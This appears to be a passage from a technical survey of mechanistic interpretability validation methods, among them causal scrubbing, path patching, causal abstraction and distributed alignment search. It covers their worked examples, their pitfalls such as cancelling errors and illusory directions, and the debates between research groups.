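The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, in which four recognised the four inputs for which the answer is yes and the others recognised cases where a pair matches. A circuit drawn from this transcoder runs directly from the inputs to the answer, but the real network can't produce the answer when the connection between its two layers is cut. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps of the computation.

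The training penalty again explains the result. If an active feature writes equally strongly to $N$ layers instead of one, the norm in the penalty grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, whereas using $N$ separate features would make the penalty about $N$ times as large. The transcoder therefore lowers its penalty by doing as much as possible in the early layers.

There are similar signs in real language models. In a longer write-up of the same work, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two types also gave different explanations of why Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell". The separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with memory of the licence. These features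 also responded to verb lists in unrelated texts, and turning them down changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to them, and in it the model appeared to simply look up the memorised text. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer version could be the correct one here.

Skipping steps can improve a graph's replacement score. If a tenth of every node's input came from error nodes, a two-step path would keep 81 per cent of its influence free of errors, and a four-step path only 66 per cent. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. They count shorter paths as an advantage because readers have less to follow, but they recognise that the shorter graph may hide steps the model takes. Skipping steps may therefore explain part of the cross-layer transcoder's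 lead on the replacement score.

One reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but rejected defining faithfulness by predictions alone, since two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. They propose a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, which would remove the advantage of writing to several layers under a single penalty. Another reader had tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how the active features were spread across the layers.

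## Causal scrubbing: testing a claimed algorithm by resampling

Most circuit scores don't depend on what researchers think the components do. Wang and colleagues got their 87 per cent by overwriting the heads outside their circuit, and they would have got the same figure if they had misdescribed every head inside it. Causal scrubbing tests such descriptions, and Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. Heatmaps have no equivalent score because they don't describe intermediate steps.

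If a description is correct, certain activations should be interchangeable. If an attention head detects only whether a name appears twice, its activation on one prompt with a repeated name should work as well as its activation on any other such prompt. An experimenter can test the description by swapping these activations and checking whether the model's performance drops.

### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

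The method comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In it, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the network, a smaller graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, and a correspondence between the two. Any part of the network without a counterpart in the smaller graph counts as irrelevant to the behaviour.

The experimenter unfolds the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. A head that feeds two later heads appears twice, and the two copies can receive different texts. The experimenter then picks a reference input and works backwards from the output to the inputs. For each node with a counterpart in the small graph, the experimenter randomly chooses another input that gives the counterpart the same value. Irrelevant parts can take their activations from any input. A single run can therefore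 combine dozens of texts.

Redwood Research prefers activations from other inputs to zeros or averages because the claim is that a part holds no relevant information, not that the model could do without it (though mixing so many inputs can create strange states of its own). The usual score resembles the normalised score for circuits, with the loss $L$ in place of the logit difference:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

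Here $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the model's loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs.

### A toy hypothesis

Suppose a network reads three digits and must output whether at least one of the first two is above 3. Its parts A, B and C all feed into part D. The hypothesis, adapted from Redwood Research's example, is that A computes whether the first digit is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D computes whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third digit are irrelevant. The reference input is 5, 6, 7, for which the answer is yes.

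| Part | What the new input must have | Possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| D | The answer yes, as for 5, 6, 7 | 2, 9, 1 |
| A | A first digit of 3 or less, as in 2, 9, 1 | 0, 4, 8 |
| B | A second digit above 3, as in 2, 9, 1 | 7, 8, 3 |
| C | No restriction | 1, 1, 6 |

The network now works with a first digit of 0 and a second digit of 8. It still outputs yes, although neither digit comes from the reference input.

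Now suppose the researcher has the threshold wrong and believes A checks whether the first digit is above 5. For the input 2, 1, 7, the correct output is no. The hypothesis permits swapping the 2 for a 4, since neither is above 5, but the network then outputs yes. If all digits are equally likely, scrubbing under this hypothesis lowers the network's accuracy from 100 to 89 per cent. Shuffling the outputs would lower it to 73 per cent, so the hypothesis recovers 60 per cent of the difference. An ordinary circuit test would keep A, B and D, overwrite C, and give a perfect score whichever threshold the researcher assumed.

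### Balanced brackets

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The team believed that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative, meaning that no bracket closes before it opens.

They then added claims about where these heads get their information. The hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the performance with an account of how the first two heads work, 84 per cent with an account of the third head instead, and 72 per cent with both. The combined hypothesis required up to 51 different inputs in one run, 42 of them for the third head, which should be able to read each position from a different string. The team concluded that the explanation was reasonable but got some details wrong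 or missed some routes through the network.

### Induction heads

The other application was to induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. If a text has already mentioned Mr Dursley, a model given "Mrs. Durs" can find the earlier "Durs" and copy the "ley" that followed it. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

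An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copies values from the positions it selects. The standard account implies that the induction head's queries and values depend only on the tokens at their own positions, while its keys depend only on the head that records previous tokens. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests these claims in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the scores below are percentages of that increase.

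| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Other first-layer heads contribute through their average attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| As above, with four first-layer heads left intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Last three tokens, with three heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

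The standard account did badly, mainly because the queries depend on more than the current token. The team had asked some of the account's proponents to guess the result, and their answers were roughly right. The hypothesis that scored 91 per cent left four heads intact, which reveals little about what they do, so the team looked for an alternative. The last hypothesis scored lower but makes a definite claim about three of those heads. They often attend to earlier copies of the current token, which gives the same result as attending to the token itself.

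### Path patching

The induction experiments are less ambitious than the bracket experiments. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, every node of the small graph just passes its input on, so the hypotheses mostly specify which connections matter and include little about what the components compute. These tests are similar to path patching, which Wang and colleagues developed for the indirect-object circuit.

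To measure how much one head directly affects a later head on the flowers prompt, the experimenter replaces the earlier head's output with its output from the corrupted prompt and holds all other heads at their clean values. The MLP layers compute as usual, so the change can reach the later head directly or through MLP layers, but not through a third head. The experimenter records the input the later head receives, then runs the clean prompt again, changing only that head's input to the recorded one. The fall in the logit difference measures the importance of the path.

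*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending this to any number of paths in any computational graph. Their paper, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), presents the extended method as a formal way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located, and describes it as efficient enough for real models. Path patching can support the claim that a path carries something the model uses, but causal scrubbing is needed to test a claim about what that something is.

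### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

The easiest way to get a high score is to claim very little. Under the hypothesis that every part of the network and all the information in it matter, no permitted swap changes anything, so the score is 100 per cent. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and can fail in more ways. In the bracket experiments, greater specificity lowered the score from 88 to 72 per cent. Large circuits have a similar advantage in ordinary circuit tests, but researchers can count a circuit's edges and compare circuits of equal size. There is no agreed measure of how specific a hypothesis is.

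Two hypotheses that permit the same swaps get the same score. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) gives the example of a program that determines whether one positive digit is larger than another by checking whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. A hypothesis with a single node that checks whether $x_0 > x_1$ passes perfectly, although the program never compares the digits directly.

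One reply was that such a hypothesis makes a claim only about the node's output, and that claim is true. If the researcher breaks the node into steps, the method can detect wrong steps. Another experiment supports this. Scheurer and colleagues took a program that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested all 24 hypotheses about that order. Under scrubbing, the correct order had zero error, and the error grew with the number of incorrect intermediate sums in the hypothesis.

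A more serious problem is that errors can cancel. Scheurer and colleagues consider a program that adds up several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2. Its answer is always 2 too high. Under a false hypothesis, the last number is irrelevant, so the experimenter may replace it at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | The same | 50% | 2 |
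| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. The program is wrong but still much better than shuffling the answers, which would give an average error of 6. Scheurer and colleagues expect cancellation mostly in models that do their task poorly, because a good model has little room to improve by accident.

Cancellation can also affect real circuits. Redwood Research notes that if a hypothesis omits the heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right answer, the resulting gain can hide the loss from another omission.

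Comparing each scrubbed run with the original run on the same input would show that the hypothesis about the last number is false, because the error changes in half the runs. A defender of the average replied that researchers often want to explain the average. If part of a model's behaviour is random interference between features, a good account of why the model performs well need not reproduce that interference on every input. The argument is reasonable if the interference is random, but researchers cannot tell from the average whether it is.

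Another proposal is to judge a hypothesis by the worst set of swaps it permits. Redwood Research suggests a similar test, in which an opponent may add details to the hypothesis to change the score as much as possible. If the researcher has left out something important, the opponent can add it. Scheurer and colleagues' examples would fail such a test, although a worst-case score is a weaker guide to how wrong a hypothesis is.

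### Costs and missing data

Unfolding the network can take a lot of computation. If each component reads from all earlier ones, every additional component doubles the number of paths, so 10 components give 1,024 paths and 20 give about a million. The experimenter only has to follow the paths in the hypothesis, which kept the bracket experiments manageable, but a detailed hypothesis about a large model could take too much computation to test.

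The method also needs inputs that agree exactly on the value being tested. If a component represents a quantity such as temperature, swapping 20.1 degrees for 20.2 would be a sensible test, but the basic method doesn't allow it. Redwood Research has experimented with a version in which the hypothesis assigns different probabilities to different swaps. For some claims, the dataset contains no other input with the same value. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at 13, 46 and 234, which is probably unique on the web.

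### What a partial score means

The score of 72 per cent in the bracket experiments is hard to interpret. The scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the original and 4.30 with shuffled answers. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed model. The score sounds better than it is because shuffling a very confident model's answers produces a very high loss, which sets a low standard for comparison. The scrubbed model may still have contained useful information that it expressed with too much confidence. The induction scores use a different zero point, so 72 per cent would mean something different there.

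A few months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." This author proposed using the scores to search for explanations, but judging the explanations by whether they help with something else, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on the method at Redwood Research, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability. The team also got mediocre scores for the indirect-object task and soon gave up this line of research. He thought other researchers made little use of causal scrubbing partly because it is a nuisance to implement and partly because it makes their explanations look bad. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy. Another commenter pointed out that the method had worked decently on many toy models,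 including networks that do modular arithmetic, for which the published explanations held up well.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still name causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate causal claims. But they leave causal scrubbing out of their own evaluation framework, where they recommend ablation, isolating components, interchange interventions and control behaviours for this purpose.

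### Axioms for every step

Causal scrubbing measures the effect of swaps only at the output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also want to compare the intermediate steps directly. They divide the network into a sequence of steps and require an explanation with the same number. For each step, the researcher must also supply a translation $\alpha_i$ from the network's activations to the explanation's symbols and a translation $\gamma_i$ from symbols back to activations.

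Let $z_i$ be the network's state after step $i$, and $s_i$ the explanation's state when it runs by itself from the start. Let $h_i$ be the explanation's version of step $i$, $r_i$ the rest of the network after that step, and $t(x)$ the network's output. The four axioms are:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(z_i) = s_i$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(z_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(z_{i-1}))$ |
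| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = r_i(\gamma_i(s_i))$ |
| Component replaceability | $t(x) = r_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(z_{i-1}))))$ |

Each equation must hold at every step for all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The component axioms check one step at a time, starting from the network's actual state. The prefix axioms run the explanation on its own earlier results, so errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the component checks guarantee only that the whole chain is wrong on at most 50 per cent of inputs. With twenty steps, that upper limit reaches 100 per cent, so the checks no longer guarantee anything about the whole chain.

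Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "$a$ or not $b$", and up to five variables. In their explanation, the first layer sorts the text into clauses. The second layer tries out truth values for the variables using 34 neurons, and the model answers yes if any of these neurons is active. They described the neurons in two ways and measured how often each description failed, given here as upper 95 per cent confidence limits:

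| When a neuron is active | Wrong about which neurons are active | Changes the output when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| If any of certain assignments of truth values makes the formula true | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| According to a decision tree over all the assignments | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simpler description is much worse at predicting the neurons but slightly better at preserving the output. This is a good argument for the equivalence axioms, because a researcher who tested only the output would choose the description that fits the network's internals less well.

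But the translations give the researcher a lot of freedom. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they translated symbols back into activations. Without this amplification, the substitutions changed up to 13.5 per cent of outputs for the simple description and 24.9 per cent for the decision trees.

The choice of which states count as equal can matter even more. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. When they treated intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, the explanation matched the network on every test input. When they instead rounded the values at the second step to one decimal place, the measured error rate was 100 per cent. The rounding may penalise differences that the network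 ignores. But if states with the same later effects count as equal, comparing intermediate steps mostly tests the output again.

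## Causal abstraction: matching a network to a simpler causal model

In causal scrubbing, researchers swap activations that should be interchangeable according to the explanation and check that the network's behavior doesn't change. In causal abstraction, they also swap activations that should differ, and the explanation has to predict the new output.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the method in three stages. The researcher writes down a simple causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how some determine others. An alignment map then says which part of the network's state stands for which variable. Finally, the researcher changes a variable in the causal model, makes the matching change in the network and compares the results. If they agree for every such change, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. With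 $\tau$ for the alignment map, $N$ for the network and $A$ for the causal model, the requirement is

$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

where $I \leftarrow i$ means setting part $I$ of the network's state to the value $i$. Intervening in the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening in the causal model.

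### One swap, worked through

Suppose a network adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The proposed causal model first computes $S = x + y$ and then outputs $S + z$, and the alignment map matches $S$ to a group of neurons $L$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9, so setting $S$ to 9 while running the causal model on (1, 2, 3) produces 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), stores the activations of $L$ and pastes them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the explanation is right, the network outputs 12.

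One success is weak evidence, however. Suppose the network really adds $y$ and $z$ first, and $L$ holds their sum. The swap then gives 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. More swaps expose the mistake:

| Input | Input that supplies $L$ | Causal model predicts | Network outputs | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | Yes |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 | No |
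| (2, 0, 7) | (3, 1, 1) | 3 + 1 + 7 = 11 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | No |
| (6, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 8) | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 6 + 2 + 8 = 16 | No |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree, which is 25 per cent here. Over all possible pairs of inputs, IIA would be 6.7 per cent, because the outputs match only when $x$ and $z$ change by the same amount. A network that computed $x + y$ at $L$ would score 100 per cent. No deletion test could tell the two networks apart, as with $a(b + c)$ and $ab + ac$.

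If the answer is only yes or no, a wrong explanation can agree about half the time by luck. Many swaps also leave the causal model's answer unchanged, so a network that ignored them would still agree with it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore paid special attention to swaps that should change the answer. They tested BERT, a language model they had further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the same answer in BERT as in the causal model. For almost every variable they tried, this set included a substantial share of the 1,000 examples. The sets were much smaller for a weaker network, which got 46 per cent of the sentence pairs right, compared with BERT's 88 per cent.

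They also trained probes, which are classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. The probes could predict the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location examined, but swapping activations showed that the relation affected BERT's answer at only a few. Integrated gradients gave high scores to locations where swaps had worked, but we can't tell from such a score what information a location holds.

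Some researchers now use IIA directly as a faithfulness score, as in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). The same paper notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate, so even a score of 100 per cent covers only those tested.

### Learning which part to swap

The early experiments assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. It has to say whether $p$ and $q$ are both 1, and its two hidden neurons are

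$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network answers yes if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. If the input is $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and the experimenter copies $p$ from an input where both are 1, the answer should change to yes. Copying $h_1$ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays no. This happens because neither neuron holds $p$ alone, but the combination $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$ equals $p$. If the experimenter copies this combination and leaves the perpendicular one unchanged, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers yes.

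Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such combinations. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the swap changes the base state $h_b$ using the source state $h_s$:

$$h' = h_b + \big(v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b\big)\,v$$

To swap several directions, the researcher rotates the state with an orthogonal matrix, replaces some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the state back. Either way, gradient descent adjusts the directions so that the network gives the causal model's predicted answer a higher probability after each swap. The network's weights stay fixed, and the researcher measures IIA on other pairs of inputs.

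Geiger, Wu and colleagues used DAS to reach an IIA of 100 per cent on two tasks. In the first, a network receives four items and determines whether the first pair and the last pair both match or both differ. The causal model has one variable for each pair, which records whether its items match. The second task compares sentences that differ by one word, and the variable records whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Further analysis showed that the subspace for this variable represented the two words separately, but not the relation between them, so the perfect IIA had not settled what the network represents.

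DAS also adjusts the explanation until it passes the test. This is harmless if the search only finds a variable that the network already uses, but it can create one that the network was not using.

### A direction the network does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first neuron is disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes $x$ to the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the replacement comes from a run with input 5.

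| What is swapped | Neurons after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second | (3, **2**, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works as well as the correct one, although it doesn't change the third neuron. The difference between the two runs comes from the disconnected neuron, and the swap writes half of that difference into the dormant neuron, which is a hidden pathway in Grant and colleagues' sense.

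Real language models have many disconnected directions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues chose an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find two directions for whether the repeated name comes first or second, one in this layer and one in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped the activations along each direction between prompts with the names in opposite order. In the table, a reduction above 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

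| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

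Swapping the entire MLP layer slightly strengthens the right answer, yet swapping just one direction within it removes nearly half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of that effect depends on the disconnected part. The effect of the direction in the residual stream does not depend on such a part, and this direction lies close to the one that most shifts the copying heads' attention from one name to the other. Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful. They tested the MLP direction on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain its effect. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

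They also found directions in MLP layers of GPT-2 XL that change a fact, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, swapping the whole layer had almost no effect. This could explain why earlier researchers could change a fact by editing the weights of a layer that didn't seem to store it.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that even the third neuron fails the test of removing the disconnected part. The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, which corresponds to the direction (0, 2, 1). The part of the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shortened vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly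 illusory direction, so the good direction does worse on the test.

But the result depends on the vector's length. If the experimenter rescales the remaining part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, both directions give 5 and both pass. Rescaling therefore removes the failure, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the good direction look worse. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the two directions, because this network's output depends on only one direction. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in their example, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

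The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 numbers differently. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of about 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, compared with about 85 per cent in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied DAS to the language model Alpaca. They warn that the logit difference can halve when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues use the logit difference because circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three components with an effect of this size would together flip the answer. Both interpretations imply that the layer does not pass on the order of the names. The groups disagree about whether DAS had suggested that it does.

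Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Those experiments trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the causal model amounted to "give the other prompt's answer", which explains nothing. Training on many facts and testing on new ones would have been more informative.

More generally, they say that a real effect of this kind would be evidence of "latent causal structure". The dormant pathway exists in the weights, and it matters to someone who wants to steer the model. But an account of what the model does with ordinary prompts can leave it out, for the same reason it can leave out an idle backup head. Despite the disagreement, Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

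### Matching any network to any algorithm

The directions in this dispute come from linear maps, which can only rotate the state before the swap. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it the notion becomes empty. Under five assumptions, some alignment map matches any network perfectly to any algorithm for the task:

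- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different states.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They admit that the third can fail in theory.

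The adding network gives a rough idea of why such a map exists. Suppose the network computes $x + y + z$ without ever computing $x + y$. Each input has its own hidden state, so a powerful enough map can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from its hidden state, compute $x + y = 3$ and put this sum in its own slot. The experimenter then replaces this sum with 9. When the map turns the slots back into a hidden state, it can produce one from which the network outputs 12, since the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The swap succeeds every time because the map itself computes $x + y$.

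A proof that a map exists does not show that it can be found in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. On the task of comparing two pairs of items, linear maps matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer, and the difference that had seemed to show where the network keeps its comparisons disappeared. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

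For the indirect-object task, the algorithm had one variable recording whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned this variable perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task even when fully trained, so in their case the map must be supplying an ability that the network lacks.

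### What limited maps can and cannot guarantee

The obvious defence is to keep the map simple. A rotation can pick out weighted sums that are already in the state, but it can't compute a new comparison or look up an answer. As the largest Pythia model learned the indirect-object task, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas the IIA of an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly 100 per cent from the start. Testing on new material also helps, since the non-linear map's IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing.

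But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store variables linearly. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map gives a low score and the researcher may wrongly reject a correct causal model. Allowing more complex maps reduces that risk but makes it more likely that the map performs the task instead of the network. Researchers who train probes faced the same trade-off and never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues suggest deciding case by case. They note that even linear maps sometimes give an IIA higher than the network's accuracy, so linear maps may also learn part of the task. Even a one-dimensional linear map can mislead, as Makelov and colleagues' example of a direction in the MLP layer shows.

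### When a part has more effect than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, swapping the learned direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference more than swapping the entire stream did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that this is common and asked whether the extra effect comes from the network or from DAS. They use a swap of the whole state as the reference for learned directions at the same place. This swap involves no learning, so it passes on only what the network has computed there.

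Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states, and $w$ the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the state. For small changes, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

If the experimenter divides the state into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping each one add up to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of swapping everything. Swapping one direction can have a larger effect than swapping everything only if swapping the others together moves the output the opposite way.

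Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the input changes only the first coordinate but the output depends on both.

| What is swapped | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Swapping along the halfway direction gains effect by moving the second coordinate, which the input never changes, and swapping along the perpendicular direction moves it back. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, with $w = (0, 1)$, swapping the whole state does nothing, but swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern, and in this example the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

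If all prompts share the same output direction, the largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the effect of the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the average change in the state. In tasks with two possible answers the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives 3.3.

DAS usually trains a direction to make the source prompt's answer as probable as possible, which rewards ever larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 1,168 combinations of a task and a model, using fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They looked at the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the entire prompt. The learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 cases, and the median effect for each model was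 1.64 to 3.00 times as large. When they instead trained directions from the same starting points to match the effect of changing the prompt, the directions' effect was within about 3 per cent of that target in the median case.

Tests inside six of the smaller models covered 18,221 combinations of a layer and a part of the sentence. DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of changing the prompt. Holding all later attention patterns fixed removed 58 per cent of DAS's total excess effect but only 10 per cent of the effect of swapping whole states. So many of the learned directions work by drawing attention to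 a position that would otherwise have received little.

This excess shows up in IIA only some of the time. In about half of the 1,103 cases, DAS had a significantly higher IIA than swapping the whole state. But when swapping the whole state already flips every answer, IIA can't rise any further, even if the learned effect is much larger. In benchmarks that rank methods by the size of their effects, the excess can raise a method's rank. On CausalGym, DAS has a median score two to three times that of swapping the whole state, so part of its lead may only reflect its training objective.

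### A check against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports a learned effect should also measure the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence. The researcher then takes the larger of these effects as the reference and reports the ratio of the learned effect to it. Any excess over 1 comes from the direction that the training objective chose and should not count as stronger evidence. If the reference is zero or negative, the learned effect is no evidence that the network uses that place. They also recommend repeating the swap with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts.

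In one example, a film review contains the words "I cherished it". At the verb in layer 10 of a small Qwen model, the learned direction has 86 per cent of the effect of changing the whole review, compared with 10 per cent for the reference. With attention held fixed, the direction's effect drops to 9 per cent. A researcher who saw only the 86 per cent figure would conclude that most of the sentiment passes through this point.

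As Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge, the check concerns the size of an effect, which is an imperfect guide to whether the direction is right. It catches the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer, where the whole layer has an effect of −8 per cent. But it also reports an excess for the direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had good reasons to trust. And it misses the misleading direction in the three-neuron network, because swapping along that direction has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state.

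An excess can also be genuine, because a state may contain opposing features, like the two routes from the second "John" with effects of 3 and −2. A direction that isolates the positive one would correctly have three times the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. They also repeated some grammar tests with sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and DAS still had 1.20 to 2.14 times the effect of the whole state. They concede that some other feature of plural words could be involved. The net effect is the right reference for how much a place contributes, but explaining how it contributes also requires looking at the opposing features. Training towards a target doesn't show whether the excess was genuine, since it would pull a direction's effect towards that target either way. It does show that the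 objective largely determines the size of a learned effect.
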